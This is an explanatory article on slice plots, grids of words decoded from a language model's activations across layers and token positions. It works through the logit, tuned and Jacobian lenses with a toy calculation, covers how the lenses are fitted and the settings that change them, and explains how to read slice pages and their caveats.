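# Slice Plots of a Language Model's Internal State

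## What is a slice plot?

A slice plot is a grid that shows what goes on inside a language model while it processes one piece of text. The text runs along one side, the model's successive stages of computation run along the other, and each square holds a word that a decoding method extracts from the model's internal numbers at that point. Researchers have drawn grids of this kind since 2020, but the name dates from July 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published an interactive version together with a new decoding method, the Jacobian lens.

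One plot from that release shows a run described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply" and wrote the numbers from one to five. The grid for this run also contains "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer and look like markers of progress through the count. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" rank near the top of the decoded word lists until the last few stages, where the grid shows what the model is about to write next. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a case of a model holding concepts internally, because the prompt asked for them, while it carries out a separate task in its output. That is a strong claim to base on a table of words, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the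 table is made.

### What happens inside the model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 50,257 entries. Each model cuts text in its own way, and a single word can become several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. A token's place in the sequence is its token position.

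The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. There is one activation for every combination of layer and position, so the activations form a grid. *Week 1*, a page from a 2026 Northeastern University course on interpretability, introduces the transformer, the design behind these models, as a grid of states. A slice plot takes its shape from this grid, which exists before anyone decodes the activations.

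Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so a running total builds up at every position. Researchers call this total the residual stream and often describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Layers write to it using attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (or multilayer perceptron), which works on what is already at its own position. A cell in the grid may therefore depend on anything earlier in the text, but never on anything later. For example, whatever appears above the third number of a count does not depend on the fourth.

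After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities and picks its next token from them. To write a longer answer, it appends that token to the text and runs again.

The model also makes a prediction at every position, not only at the end. While processing "Count to five", it computes a prediction for what follows "Count", even though the user has already supplied the next word. People who know these systems only as chatbots find this odd. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, an unplanned discussion of this fact took up much of the session. Because of it, each column of the grid builds towards its own prediction.

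A model normally applies the unembedding only to the last layer's vectors. But the vectors in the middle layers have the same length, so a researcher can decode them too. A fixed rule for decoding them is called a lens, and the ranked list of tokens it produces is called a read-out. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers' vectors.

### A block of numbers with three axes

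A lens produces a score for every vocabulary token at every layer and position, so the data behind a slice plot have three axes. Twenty tokens of text in the largest GPT-2 give 20 × 48 × 50,257 scores, or about 48 million, while a grid with one word per cell has room for only 960 words. Any two-dimensional plot must therefore omit nearly all of the data, and what it omits depends on the type of plot.

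Fixing the position gives a table of layers against vocabulary, which follows a single point in the text through the depth of the model. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face tutorial, shows two such tables for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", run on Google's small, 34-layer open model Gemma 3 4B. With the logit lens, the last position decodes to weak continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, then to "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and to "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" ranks first at the same position from layer 22 to layer 24, and at layer 25 the list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The animal is an intermediate concept that the prompt never names and the model has to work out to reach the answer.

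Fixing the layer instead gives a table of text positions against vocabulary, which is useful for finding where in a passage a concept first arises.

Fixing the vocabulary token gives a map of positions against layers, with the token's rank in each cell. In the counting example, such a map for "halfway" would show the positions and layers where the word ranks high, including those where it does not rank first.

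The familiar grid of words is, strictly, none of these, because it takes a maximum along the vocabulary axis instead of fixing a value on any axis. It keeps both position and layer and prints the highest-scoring token in each cell, so a token that came second in every cell would never appear. For example, Lincroft and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower" in layer 20. The grid prints only "France" in that cell, and a reader has to open the full list to see "Paris", the answer the model goes on to give.

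The word "slice" may refer to cuts through this block. Anthropic uses the term "slice page" in the README for *jacobian-lens*, the code it released with the paper, but doesn't say there why it chose the term.

### How the picture changed

The format goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). Nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 over part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the logit lens's top guess in each cell. The input tokens ran along the bottom and the correct next tokens along the top. Each cell's colour showed the score of its guess, and an outline marked cells whose guess matched the model's final choice. The plots skipped every other layer to save space.

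The guesses in the cells improved with depth. The lowest layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the upper layers refined them. After "GPT-3, an", some early guesses were "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" before it became the correct "oregressive". Because the top guess reflects only one of 50,257 scores, nostalgebraist added separate grids for the rank of the model's eventual answer and for the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

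The post also gives an early example of the lens missing information. When GPT-2 reached the second occurrence of the phrase "when people say plasma" in a text, it correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked far down until the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of "plasma" in order to copy it, yet the grid did not show one at that position. nostalgebraist concluded that the lens reveals only some of what is going on.

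Three years later, the grid became a way to compare lenses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows two grids, one above the other, for the same text and the same model, GPT-Neo-2.7B. The upper grid uses the logit lens and has nothing interpretable before layer 21. The lower grid uses the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to bring its read-out as close as possible to the model's final prediction, and there the early layers are readable too. I think this is the most instructive figure in the format's history, because both grids decode identical activations, so every difference between them comes from the decoder. The paper also reports that for two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

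Later tools let the user make these choices. In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) built a grid where the user can switch the decoder, decode only what the attention or feed-forward component adds at a layer, and recolour the cells by probability or by the read-out's uncertainty. A second diagram traces how much each component contributes to the prediction. Their worked example examines a mistake by Mistral 7B Instruct, which was asked to reverse 13843234 and wrote 43234381, with the 8 and the 3 near the end swapped. The ordinary grid showed lower probabilities for the wrong digit than for its correct neighbours. When they decoded the feed-forward contributions alone, the missing 8 appeared in the fourth layer from the end. They then used the tool to replace part of an activation, putting an 8 in place of the 3. The model wrote the two digits in the right order but added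 an extra digit at the end.

At about the same time, in October 2025, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF, 2025) opened a public beta of its Workbench. NDIF runs large open models on remote machines for researchers, and students on the Northeastern course use the Workbench to make logit-lens heatmaps without writing code.

Anthropic's July 2026 release of the Jacobian lens changed what the word in a cell means. The logit lens and the tuned lens both estimate the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the Jacobian lens as characterising how an activation influences the model's outputs, including tokens the model may produce much later. The README for *jacobian-lens* gives the example of a face drawn in keyboard characters. At the "^" that stands for the nose, the cells for the middle layers show "nose", a word that never appears in the prompt. The word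 makes sense as a name for the thing drawn, though it would be a strange guess at the next character.

The new page also lets the user pin a token and see a map of its rank in every cell next to the grid. For Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues show 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100 so that each number gives the layer's depth as a percentage, and they warn that roughly the first third is noise. Outsiders can make similar plots for open models. By 10 July, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offered ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B. In October, its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced an improved version called the "J++ Lens".

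### What the words might mean

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so some word always comes first, and seeing a word in a cell doesn't by itself prove that the model's state contains the matching concept. Northeastern University has its students debate an example from Wendler and colleagues (2024), who had a model translate from French to Chinese and found English words in the middle layers using the logit lens. The model may work through English internally, or the unembedding, shaped mostly by English text, may tend to turn any vector into English words. The grid looks the same either way. Hindsight is also a problem. As *J-Space* points out about the web-spinning prompt, a list with "spider" in it looks convincing partly because the reader already knows the answer.

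Even if the words really are represented in Claude's activations, the model may not be using them. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, raises this possibility and compares it to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. "Halfway" might be decodable from the activations and still play no part in getting from three to four. "Consciousness" calls for even more care, because the prompt asked the model to introspect, and Gurnee and colleagues found in other experiments that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the read-out almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it.

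## How is the word in each cell computed?

Each of the three main lenses starts with h, the activation in the cell. The logit lens leaves h unchanged, the tuned lens applies its learned correction, and the Jacobian lens multiplies h by a matrix J, which estimates the average effect of the remaining layers. All three then apply the model's own last steps, which normalise the vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U and convert the scores into probabilities.

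A model with two numbers per vector and a three-word vocabulary is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose W_U assigns "spider" the direction (1, 0), "legs" (0, 1) and "eight" (−1, 0), and that a middle-layer cell holds h = (0, 2). The words come from the web-spinning prompt, and the numbers are arbitrary.

### The logit lens

The formula is `softmax(W_U norm(h))`. The norm step divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which puts long and short vectors on the same scale. For (0, 2), the mean of the squared entries is 2 and its square root is 1.41, so dividing by 1.41 gives (0, 1.41). Multiplying by `W_U` then gives each token a score, which is the dot product of the normalised vector with the token's direction (the sum of the products of their matching entries). "Legs" scores 1.41 and the other two words score 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides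 by the total, which gives "legs" 67% and the other words 16% each, so the grid prints "legs".

Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the printed word or the ranks. In the toy model, normalisation doesn't change the order either. Real models also multiply each entry by a learned gain during normalisation, and GPT-2 adds a learned constant, which contributes the same amount to a given token's score in every cell. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's results on GPT-2, reports a correlation of 0.66 between this amount and the logarithm of the token's frequency in text, so common tokens start with an advantage. Removing the constant worsened the logit lens's typical rank for the model's own next token at the lowest layer from 43 to 910.

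The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as it does at the end. This is roughly true in late layers, because the remaining layers add little to the residual stream, but much less true in early ones.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens uses `softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))`, where A h + b is a learned affine correction with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) motivates the correction by noting that the more layers separate two activations, the more their statistics differ, so it makes less sense to decode both in the same way.

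In the toy model, suppose text of this kind nearly always continues with "eight". Training might then leave h unchanged and add b = (−2, −2), which gives (−2, 0) and prints "eight". But an activation of (0, 0), which contains no information, would also give "eight", because b alone is enough to produce it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, A did almost nothing and b accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in prediction. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input there. Readable words in the early layers of a tuned-lens grid may therefore reflect typical text more than the activation in the cell.

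### The Jacobian lens

The formula is `softmax(W_U norm(J h))`, and the new ingredient is J. Imagine changing one number in h very slightly and letting the model finish its computation. The final-layer vectors shift a little, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these shifts: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of a final vector changes when the j-th number of h changes. J is the average of many such tables. In symbols,

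`J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]`

where ℓ is the layer, t is the source position, t′ is a target position at or after t, and E stands for the average over source positions, target positions and prompts.

Let J in the toy model be [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. Multiplying it by (0, 2), the same activation that gave "legs" under the logit lens, gives (0×0 + 1×2, −1×0 + 0×2), or (2, 0), which normalises to (1.41, 0). "Spider" now scores 1.41, "legs" 0 and "eight" −1.41. After softmax, "spider" has a probability of 77%, so the grid shows "spider".

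| Lens | Vector before normalisation | After normalisation | "spider" | "legs" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (0, 2) | (0, 1.41) | 16% | 67% | 16% |
| Tuned, with b = (−2, −2) | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| Jacobian | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 77% | 19% | 5% |

The same calculation can start by multiplying W_U by J, which gives one vector per token, called the token's J-lens vector at that layer. In the toy model, these vectors are (0, 1) for "spider", (−1, 0) for "legs" and (0, −1) for "eight". The activation (0, 2) points in the same direction as the vector for "spider", although in the final layer that direction corresponds to "legs". Researchers can use these vectors to check an activation for one word without scoring the whole vocabulary, or to add or remove a word's direction in an experiment.

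Each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of h reaches the end unchanged, alongside whatever the later layers compute from it. This unchanged part corresponds to the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it was. Setting J equal to the identity turns the Jacobian lens into exactly the logit lens, and *J-Lens* used this fact to check its code.

### What averaging keeps and what it removes

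A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular way the activation is used in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to isolate the general tendency, because they want the read-out to show what the model could say in a suitable context rather than what it is about to say in this one.

The toy J could be the average of the Jacobians from two contexts, [[0, 1], [−1, 1]] and [[0, 1], [−1, −1]]. Applied to h = (0, 2), the first gives (2, 2), which favours "spider" and "legs" equally. The second gives (2, −2), which favours "spider" and counts against "legs". The average of the two results is (2, 0), because both contexts push equally towards "spider" and their opposite pushes on "legs" cancel.

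Averaging over later target positions helps the lens pick up words that the model may use later in the text. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked for, illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". When the model reaches "Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the rest of the sentence shows which are relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to come directly after "Jordan" but likely to come a few words later, so a lens that considers only the next token would probably not rank it highly.

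Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the averaging favours. How strongly J transmits a direction is the product of three factors: the average size of its effect on the final layer, how steady that effect is across later positions, and how similar it is across contexts. A document's topic has a steady effect, whereas the grammatical type of the current word changes too quickly to have one. They give the sentence "today is opposite day" as an example of a context that lowers the third factor, because it changes how the model has to process everything after it. In several open models, J-lens directions were consistently steadier than random ones by these measures.

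Averaging can weaken or remove a concept that matters in the current prompt if the model uses that concept differently elsewhere. One alternative is to use the exact Jacobian at each activation, which *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested on Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. The paper suggests that the surrounding context adds noise to this local Jacobian and probably makes its read-outs worse. Some averaging therefore seems useful, even though it discards information about the current prompt.

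Position pairs also contribute very unevenly to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each source position affects each target position and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. In some of these pairs, the target is the source itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few hub positions that influence many later positions or are influenced by many earlier ones. When they built J from only the most influential 10% to 20% of positions, it recovered intermediate concepts significantly better.

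### Fitting the matrix

Each layer of each model needs its own J, which has to be computed only once. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. The program runs the model on a sequence and stores the activations, then uses backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a neural network. Backpropagation works backwards from an output to everything that influenced it.

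Each backward pass starts from one entry of the final-layer vector, summed over all positions in the sequence, and gives the derivative of that sum with respect to every activation in every layer. Averaging these derivatives over the source positions yields one row of J for each layer. Because of the sum, one pass covers all the target positions, instead of one pass for each. The sum includes targets that come before the source, but those terms are zero because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The program repeats this for each entry of the vector, so GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 numbers per vector, needs 1,024 backward passes per sequence. In practice, programs run many of them in parallel. The program then averages the results over sequences. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to a different family of models, specifies equal weight for each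 sequence.

A usable lens needs far fewer than 1,000 sequences. According to the README for *jacobian-lens*, about 100 are enough, and Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium, found that the error in J shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 needs roughly sixteen times as many prompts for the same precision. The larger error in early layers is one reason the lower part of a plot is noisy.

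In the same analysis, fitting GPT-2 medium on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip. The maker of *jspace-lenses* fitted a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters overnight on an Apple laptop, using 40 prompts at about nine minutes each. The reviewer's team fitted a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips, but used only four prompts. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* records a much more thorough fit, which used 250 prompts and took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight H200s each.

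In GPT-2 medium, multiplying by J adds only about 2% to the arithmetic of a logit-lens read-out, because most of that arithmetic goes into scoring the whole vocabulary. A full read-out at one layer takes about 17% as much arithmetic as running the model, so a grid with all 24 layers takes about four times as much as running the model. A read-out takes a smaller share in large models, because their vocabularies are smaller relative to the length of their vectors.

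### Choices that change the plot

Two plots with the same label may have been calculated with different target layers. The target is the final layer in the formula in Gurnee and colleagues' main text, the pseudocode in their appendix, and the README for the released code. But the appendix also gives the penultimate layer as the default for Sonnet 4.5.

When the target is the penultimate layer, the calculation estimates the vector just before the model's last block, then skips that block and applies the unembedding to the estimate. Gurnee and colleagues observed that including the last block sometimes added noise to the read-outs, possibly because that block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. In their tests on Sonnet 4.5, the penultimate target was slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

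Both versions are in use. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, which follows the released code, targets the last block by default. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* targets the penultimate layer and describes that recipe as faithful to the paper. A Hugging Face collection also titled *jacobian-lens* passes the target layer to the fitting function as an option, so anyone comparing two plots has to check this setting.

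The formula also averages over target positions, whereas the pseudocode and the released code add them up. If every pair of source and target counts equally and all prompts have the same length, the two versions of J differ only by a constant factor, which is 64.5 for 128 positions and is cancelled by normalisation. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, shows the effect at the last layer, where averaging over pairs gives a shrunken identity matrix instead of the identity. But the formula could also mean averaging over the targets of each source first. That would give more weight to pairs late in the sequence, where each source has few targets, and would change J by more than a constant factor.

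The overall size of J has no meaning. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that one can rescale the activations at each layer and adjust the weights to compensate, which changes the size of J but not the function the model computes.

A small change in an activation can alter both the information that attention passes to later positions and how much attention each position receives. Freezing the attention pattern when computing J excludes the second effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that, with the pattern frozen, removing a J-lens direction could affect the model's output more. They also tried taking the median instead of the mean, because some prompts give Jacobians with extremely large entries, but the mean did slightly better at recovering concepts with the penultimate target.

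Anthropic's researchers describe the results as fairly consistent across these recipes. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds a larger difference in the same tests. Lenses restricted to the current position were only mildly better than the logit lens, and the reviewer attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage to later positions. The reviewer adds that the researchers still considered the restricted version better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

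Many people who fit lenses also leave out the first few positions of each sequence, where activations are often unusually large. The reviewer's team skipped four and the maker of *jspace-lenses* skipped sixteen. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from this on Sonnet 4.5. But *J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2 small, skipping 32 positions improved the typical rank of the model's next token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, although the logit lens still did far better.

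Mistakes in these details are hard to spot. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts, all of which produced plausible numbers. One used the activation entering a block instead of the one leaving it, which gives the Jacobian of the neighbouring layer. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, where 1 means identical directions, so the error looked like ordinary noise. After the corrections, the similarity for twelve test words was 0.998. A grid full of sensible words is therefore weak evidence that the code is right.

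### What the linear approximation assumes

A derivative predicts the effect of a tiny change, but the lens applies it to the whole activation and uses one matrix in place of all the remaining layers. The lens also has no constant term, although the best linear approximation of a curved function usually needs one.

The approximation works well for small changes. *JLence* compared J's predictions with the effect of nudging the activations in four models and found differences of 0.5% to 2.1%. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) approximated a single layer this way and found an error of about 5%. Neither test shows how accurate J is for a complete activation passing through dozens of layers.

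An average derivative can predict a change in the wrong direction, as an example from *J-Comm* (2026) shows. The function in the example takes two numbers, leaves the second unchanged and turns the first, x, into 2 + x − 2x². The slope of this expression is −3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = −1, so the average slope is 1, which matches neither point. Starting from x = 1, the average predicts that raising x by 0.2 raises the result by 0.2, but the result falls by 0.68. Ostrow and colleagues show with four open models that a language model's average Jacobian may likewise look unlike every individual Jacobian.

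Researchers also disagree about why average derivatives should work better than a fitted line. The reviewer's explanation is that if the model's current state represents basketball, regression (the usual way of fitting a line) predicts everything the final layer will probably represent, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures only what changes when the basketball component grows by a tiny amount, so it is less likely to include those associations.

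Yan and colleagues, however, prove that the two methods give the same matrix if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The function x³ shows why the distribution matters. If x is drawn from a standard bell curve, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If x is instead always 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the regression slope is 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This objection weakens Yan and colleagues' interpretation of J as nearly the best linear predictor, so the reviewer's distinction may still hold. Comparing the tuned lens with the Jacobian lens cannot settle the question, because the two also differ in other ways. Training fits the tuned lens to the next-token prediction and gives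 it a constant term.

Yan and colleagues' analysis helps explain why early layers are hard to read. They distinguish the error caused by approximating a curved function with a straight line from the error caused by using average derivatives instead of the best line. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the source layer approaches the target. In GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* traced poor next-token read-outs to a few directions that J amplifies about ten times as much as the part of the activation that passes through unchanged. These directions favour grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity to J, which moves it towards the logit lens, improved the read-outs at every layer.

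Two newer lenses compute J differently. The *R-lens* modifies the backward pass to limit how far errors spread, without changing the model's forward computation, and its creators report clearer words in early layers. The J++ lens changes how the Jacobians are averaged. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines the eight matrices using weights, some of which can be negative.

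## How is a slice page read?

The grid on a slice page has room for only one word per cell, so the page also shows the same scores in other ways. The page for the counting prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has three columns. The left column contains the prompt, the grid and, below it, a heatmap. The other two contain longer lists of words, with line charts.

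According to the README for *jacobian-lens*, clicking a cell selects its position and layer and pins its word. The selection determines what the other two columns show. The page charts the rank of each pinned word and adds the word to the heatmap.

### The grid

The bottom row shows the model's actual output, which is its next-token prediction at each position. The earliest layers are at the top of the page, the reverse of nostalgebraist's grids. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies the word "crookedly", for example, "ook" and "edly" are separate tokens, and the last layers of the "ook" column show "edly". A reader comparing the bottom row with the text therefore needs to shift it by one place. Even then, the two often differ within the prompt, because people don't always write the model's top prediction.

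The bottom row is a useful baseline. If a word higher up the column also appears at the bottom, it may just be an early version of the next-token prediction. A word that appears in neither the bottom row nor the text is a better candidate for an intermediate concept.

Slice pages don't all label layers the same way. The released code counts from zero, so the bottom row for the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B is layer 33. Plots of Claude models label rows by percentage of depth, in steps of about four points (67, 71, 75, 79 and so on). Dividing an open model's layer number by its last layer's number makes the two comparable. In the web-spinning example from *J-Space*, "spiders" ranked first in Gemma's read-out from layer 22 to layer 24, or 67% to 73% of the depth.

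### The number beside each word

Each word in the grid has a small raised number. The README describes the word as the lens's top-1 word and the number as the word's rank over the full vocabulary. If the page picked the top word from all tokens, the number would always be 1, so it may pick only from tokens that are real words and then print the word's rank among all tokens. "Nose" with a raised 3 would then mean that two other tokens, perhaps a line break and a bracket, scored higher.

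The README doesn't mention a filter, so this is an inference from its wording. Other displays of lens read-outs do use filters. For one of their figures, Gurnee and colleagues took the top 20 tokens in each read-out, then removed fragments that would not display properly. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an independent viewer, leaves out chat-formatting markers, end-of-text markers and whitespace-only tokens.

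Filtering makes a grid easier to read, but it can also make a weak read-out look strong. If the 40 highest-scoring tokens in a cell are all punctuation and stray fragments, the grid still prints a word there in the usual type, and only the raised 41 indicates its low rank. Filtering can also hide the model's real prediction. If the model is about to start a new line, the most accurate entry for the bottom row is a line break, which a filtered grid would replace with the highest-ranked word.

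### The other panels

The middle column shows the full read-out at every layer for the selected position, which is useful for seeing how a computation develops. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to focus on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". For the token "ook", the read-outs start with "arithmetic" and "math", move on to "nine" and then "seven", and end with "edly".

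The right column shows the read-out at every position for one fixed layer, so the reader can see how the contents change along the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of eight animals followed by eight colours. By the eighth animal, animal words dominated the read-out at layer 79. After a single colour, colour words had displaced most of the animal words.

The line charts show how a pinned token's rank changes across the layers at the selected position and across the positions at the selected layer. The heatmap shows its rank in every cell. These panels can reveal a word that never ranks first. In GPT-2, a token ranked 50th is in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary but would not appear in the grid. Ranks do not show margins, so a word ranked first may lead by a lot or by very little.

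A pinned token is one vocabulary entry, and most vocabularies have separate entries for "nose", "Nose" and "nose" with a space in front. In *Jacobian Lens Playground*, users keep the leading space by copying a special mark along with the word. When Gurnee and colleagues decoded a direction associated with numerical limits, the top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". A chart that follows only one of these could show a drop in rank when the concept has only moved to another spelling. Pinning several forms of a word guards against misreading such a drop.

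### Other viewers

The released code can save a slice page as a self-contained file that records one finished run. Neuronpedia instead connects its display to a running model. In its example, a Qwen model receives the web-spinning question, and "spiders" is the top entry in the resulting list. Users can choose other models from a menu and swap one concept for another to see whether the answer changes. Neuronpedia's staff found it easy to overdo these swaps on small models, where they had to select fewer layers to get the result they wanted.

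*Jacobian Lens Playground* lets the user chat with a model, then combines the candidates from every position in the latest reply into one ranked list. A blue strip beside each word marks the layers where it appears. The list quickly shows whether a word came up at all, but a word's place in it is not its rank in any particular cell. To find out where in the reply the word arose, the reader has to go back to individual cells. The site hides lenses fitted only to a model's base version, because they are not valid for the chat version. On any slice page, it is worth checking that the lens was fitted to the exact model shown.

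Some viewers let the reader change the lens without changing the text. *Jacobian Lens Playground* has a setting that compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens. *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive page about a small open model, has a switch between the two. In its examples, a concept that the logit lens ranks 999th or lower can rank in the top few in the middle layers under the Jacobian lens.

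### A face and a sum

The face drawn in keyboard characters is a good first exercise. Selecting the "^" shows its read-outs in the middle column, and "nose" appears in the middle layers. The word cannot depend on anything drawn below the "^", so it must come from the character itself and the part of the face above it.

Pinning "nose" would help narrow down what the word means here. If it ranked high only at the "^", that would suggest the model had identified that character as the nose. If it ranked high throughout the drawing, it might be one of several face-related words that appear once the model has recognised a face. The grid alone may not distinguish these cases, because "nose" could rank second at many other positions.

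The face also shows how much a page's contents depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on this prompt. The Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens gave whitespace. Whitespace is a sensible prediction in a drawing made of spaced-out characters, so the tuned lens was working as trained. But if the page filtered out whitespace, the tuned lens's cells would show lower-ranked words, which a reader could easily mistake for concepts.

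In the second example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. The researchers tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of the prompt.

None of the three numbers ranks high in roughly the first third of the model. They then climb together through the early workspace layers and separate at around layer 71. The number 21 reaches rank 1 first, 42 follows about eight points (two rows of the grid) later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. Someone reading down the column would see the intermediate results in the order the calculation needs them, and patching experiments support that order.

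In the grid, 42 seems to arrive after 21, but the rank chart shows it climbing alongside 21 for many layers before that. The model may begin several steps of the calculation at once, or the early climb may reflect a general signal that the answer is a number, which would raise many numbers together. When the answer is a number, read-outs do tend to include other numbers too. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the read-out along with "39", "41", "43", "fifty" and "thirty".

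A reader could test the second explanation by pinning a number that plays no part in the sum, such as 35. If it climbed with the others and then fell away, the shared climb would be weak evidence about the calculation, and the later separation would be the evidence that matters. The paper's figure also has sliders for changing the numbers in the sum, so readers can check whether the order holds in other cases.

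### Three bands of layers

The columns in these examples have noise at the top, concepts in the middle and the next token at the bottom. Gurnee and colleagues call these bands sensory, workspace and motor. In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace band runs from roughly layer 38 to 92. Of the 25 rows in a plot, nine are above this band, fourteen are in it and two are below it.

The researchers' first evidence for the bands comes from the J-lens vectors and does not involve any particular prompt. For each pair of layers, they measured whether words with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at the other. The layers fell into three blocks, with high similarity between layers in the same block. They then calculated four statistics for each layer.

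Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where one of the lens's top few tokens matches the model's own top prediction. It measures how closely a layer's read-outs resemble the model's output.

Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens score far above the rest. It is zero when the scores in a cell follow a bell curve. If one token in a vocabulary of 1,000 scored 10 and all the others scored 0, the excess kurtosis would be about 995. A grid looks equally full in both cases, so readers need this statistic to tell them apart.

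Persistence measures how often the top token at one position is also the top token a few positions later, compared with how often this happens when the positions are shuffled. High persistence would appear in a grid as the same word repeated along a row. A topic can last a whole sentence, while the next token usually changes at every step.

Effective dimension is the share of the activation's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. When it is small, the vectors for different words lie mostly in a few directions, so the lens distinguishes the words poorly. Unlike the other three statistics, it depends only on the lens, so it is the same for every text.

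| Statistic | Before about layer 38 | About layers 38 to 92 | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero for most of the band | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| Persistence | Near the shuffled level | Highest | Falls back towards the shuffled level |
| Effective dimension | Small | Much larger | Larger again |

All four statistics change at roughly the same depths, which makes the boundaries more convincing than any one statistic would. But all four come from the Jacobian lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. Gurnee and colleagues also note that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models. The figures of 38 and 92 are therefore only a rough guide for other models, although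 Gemma's "spiders" falls well inside that range.

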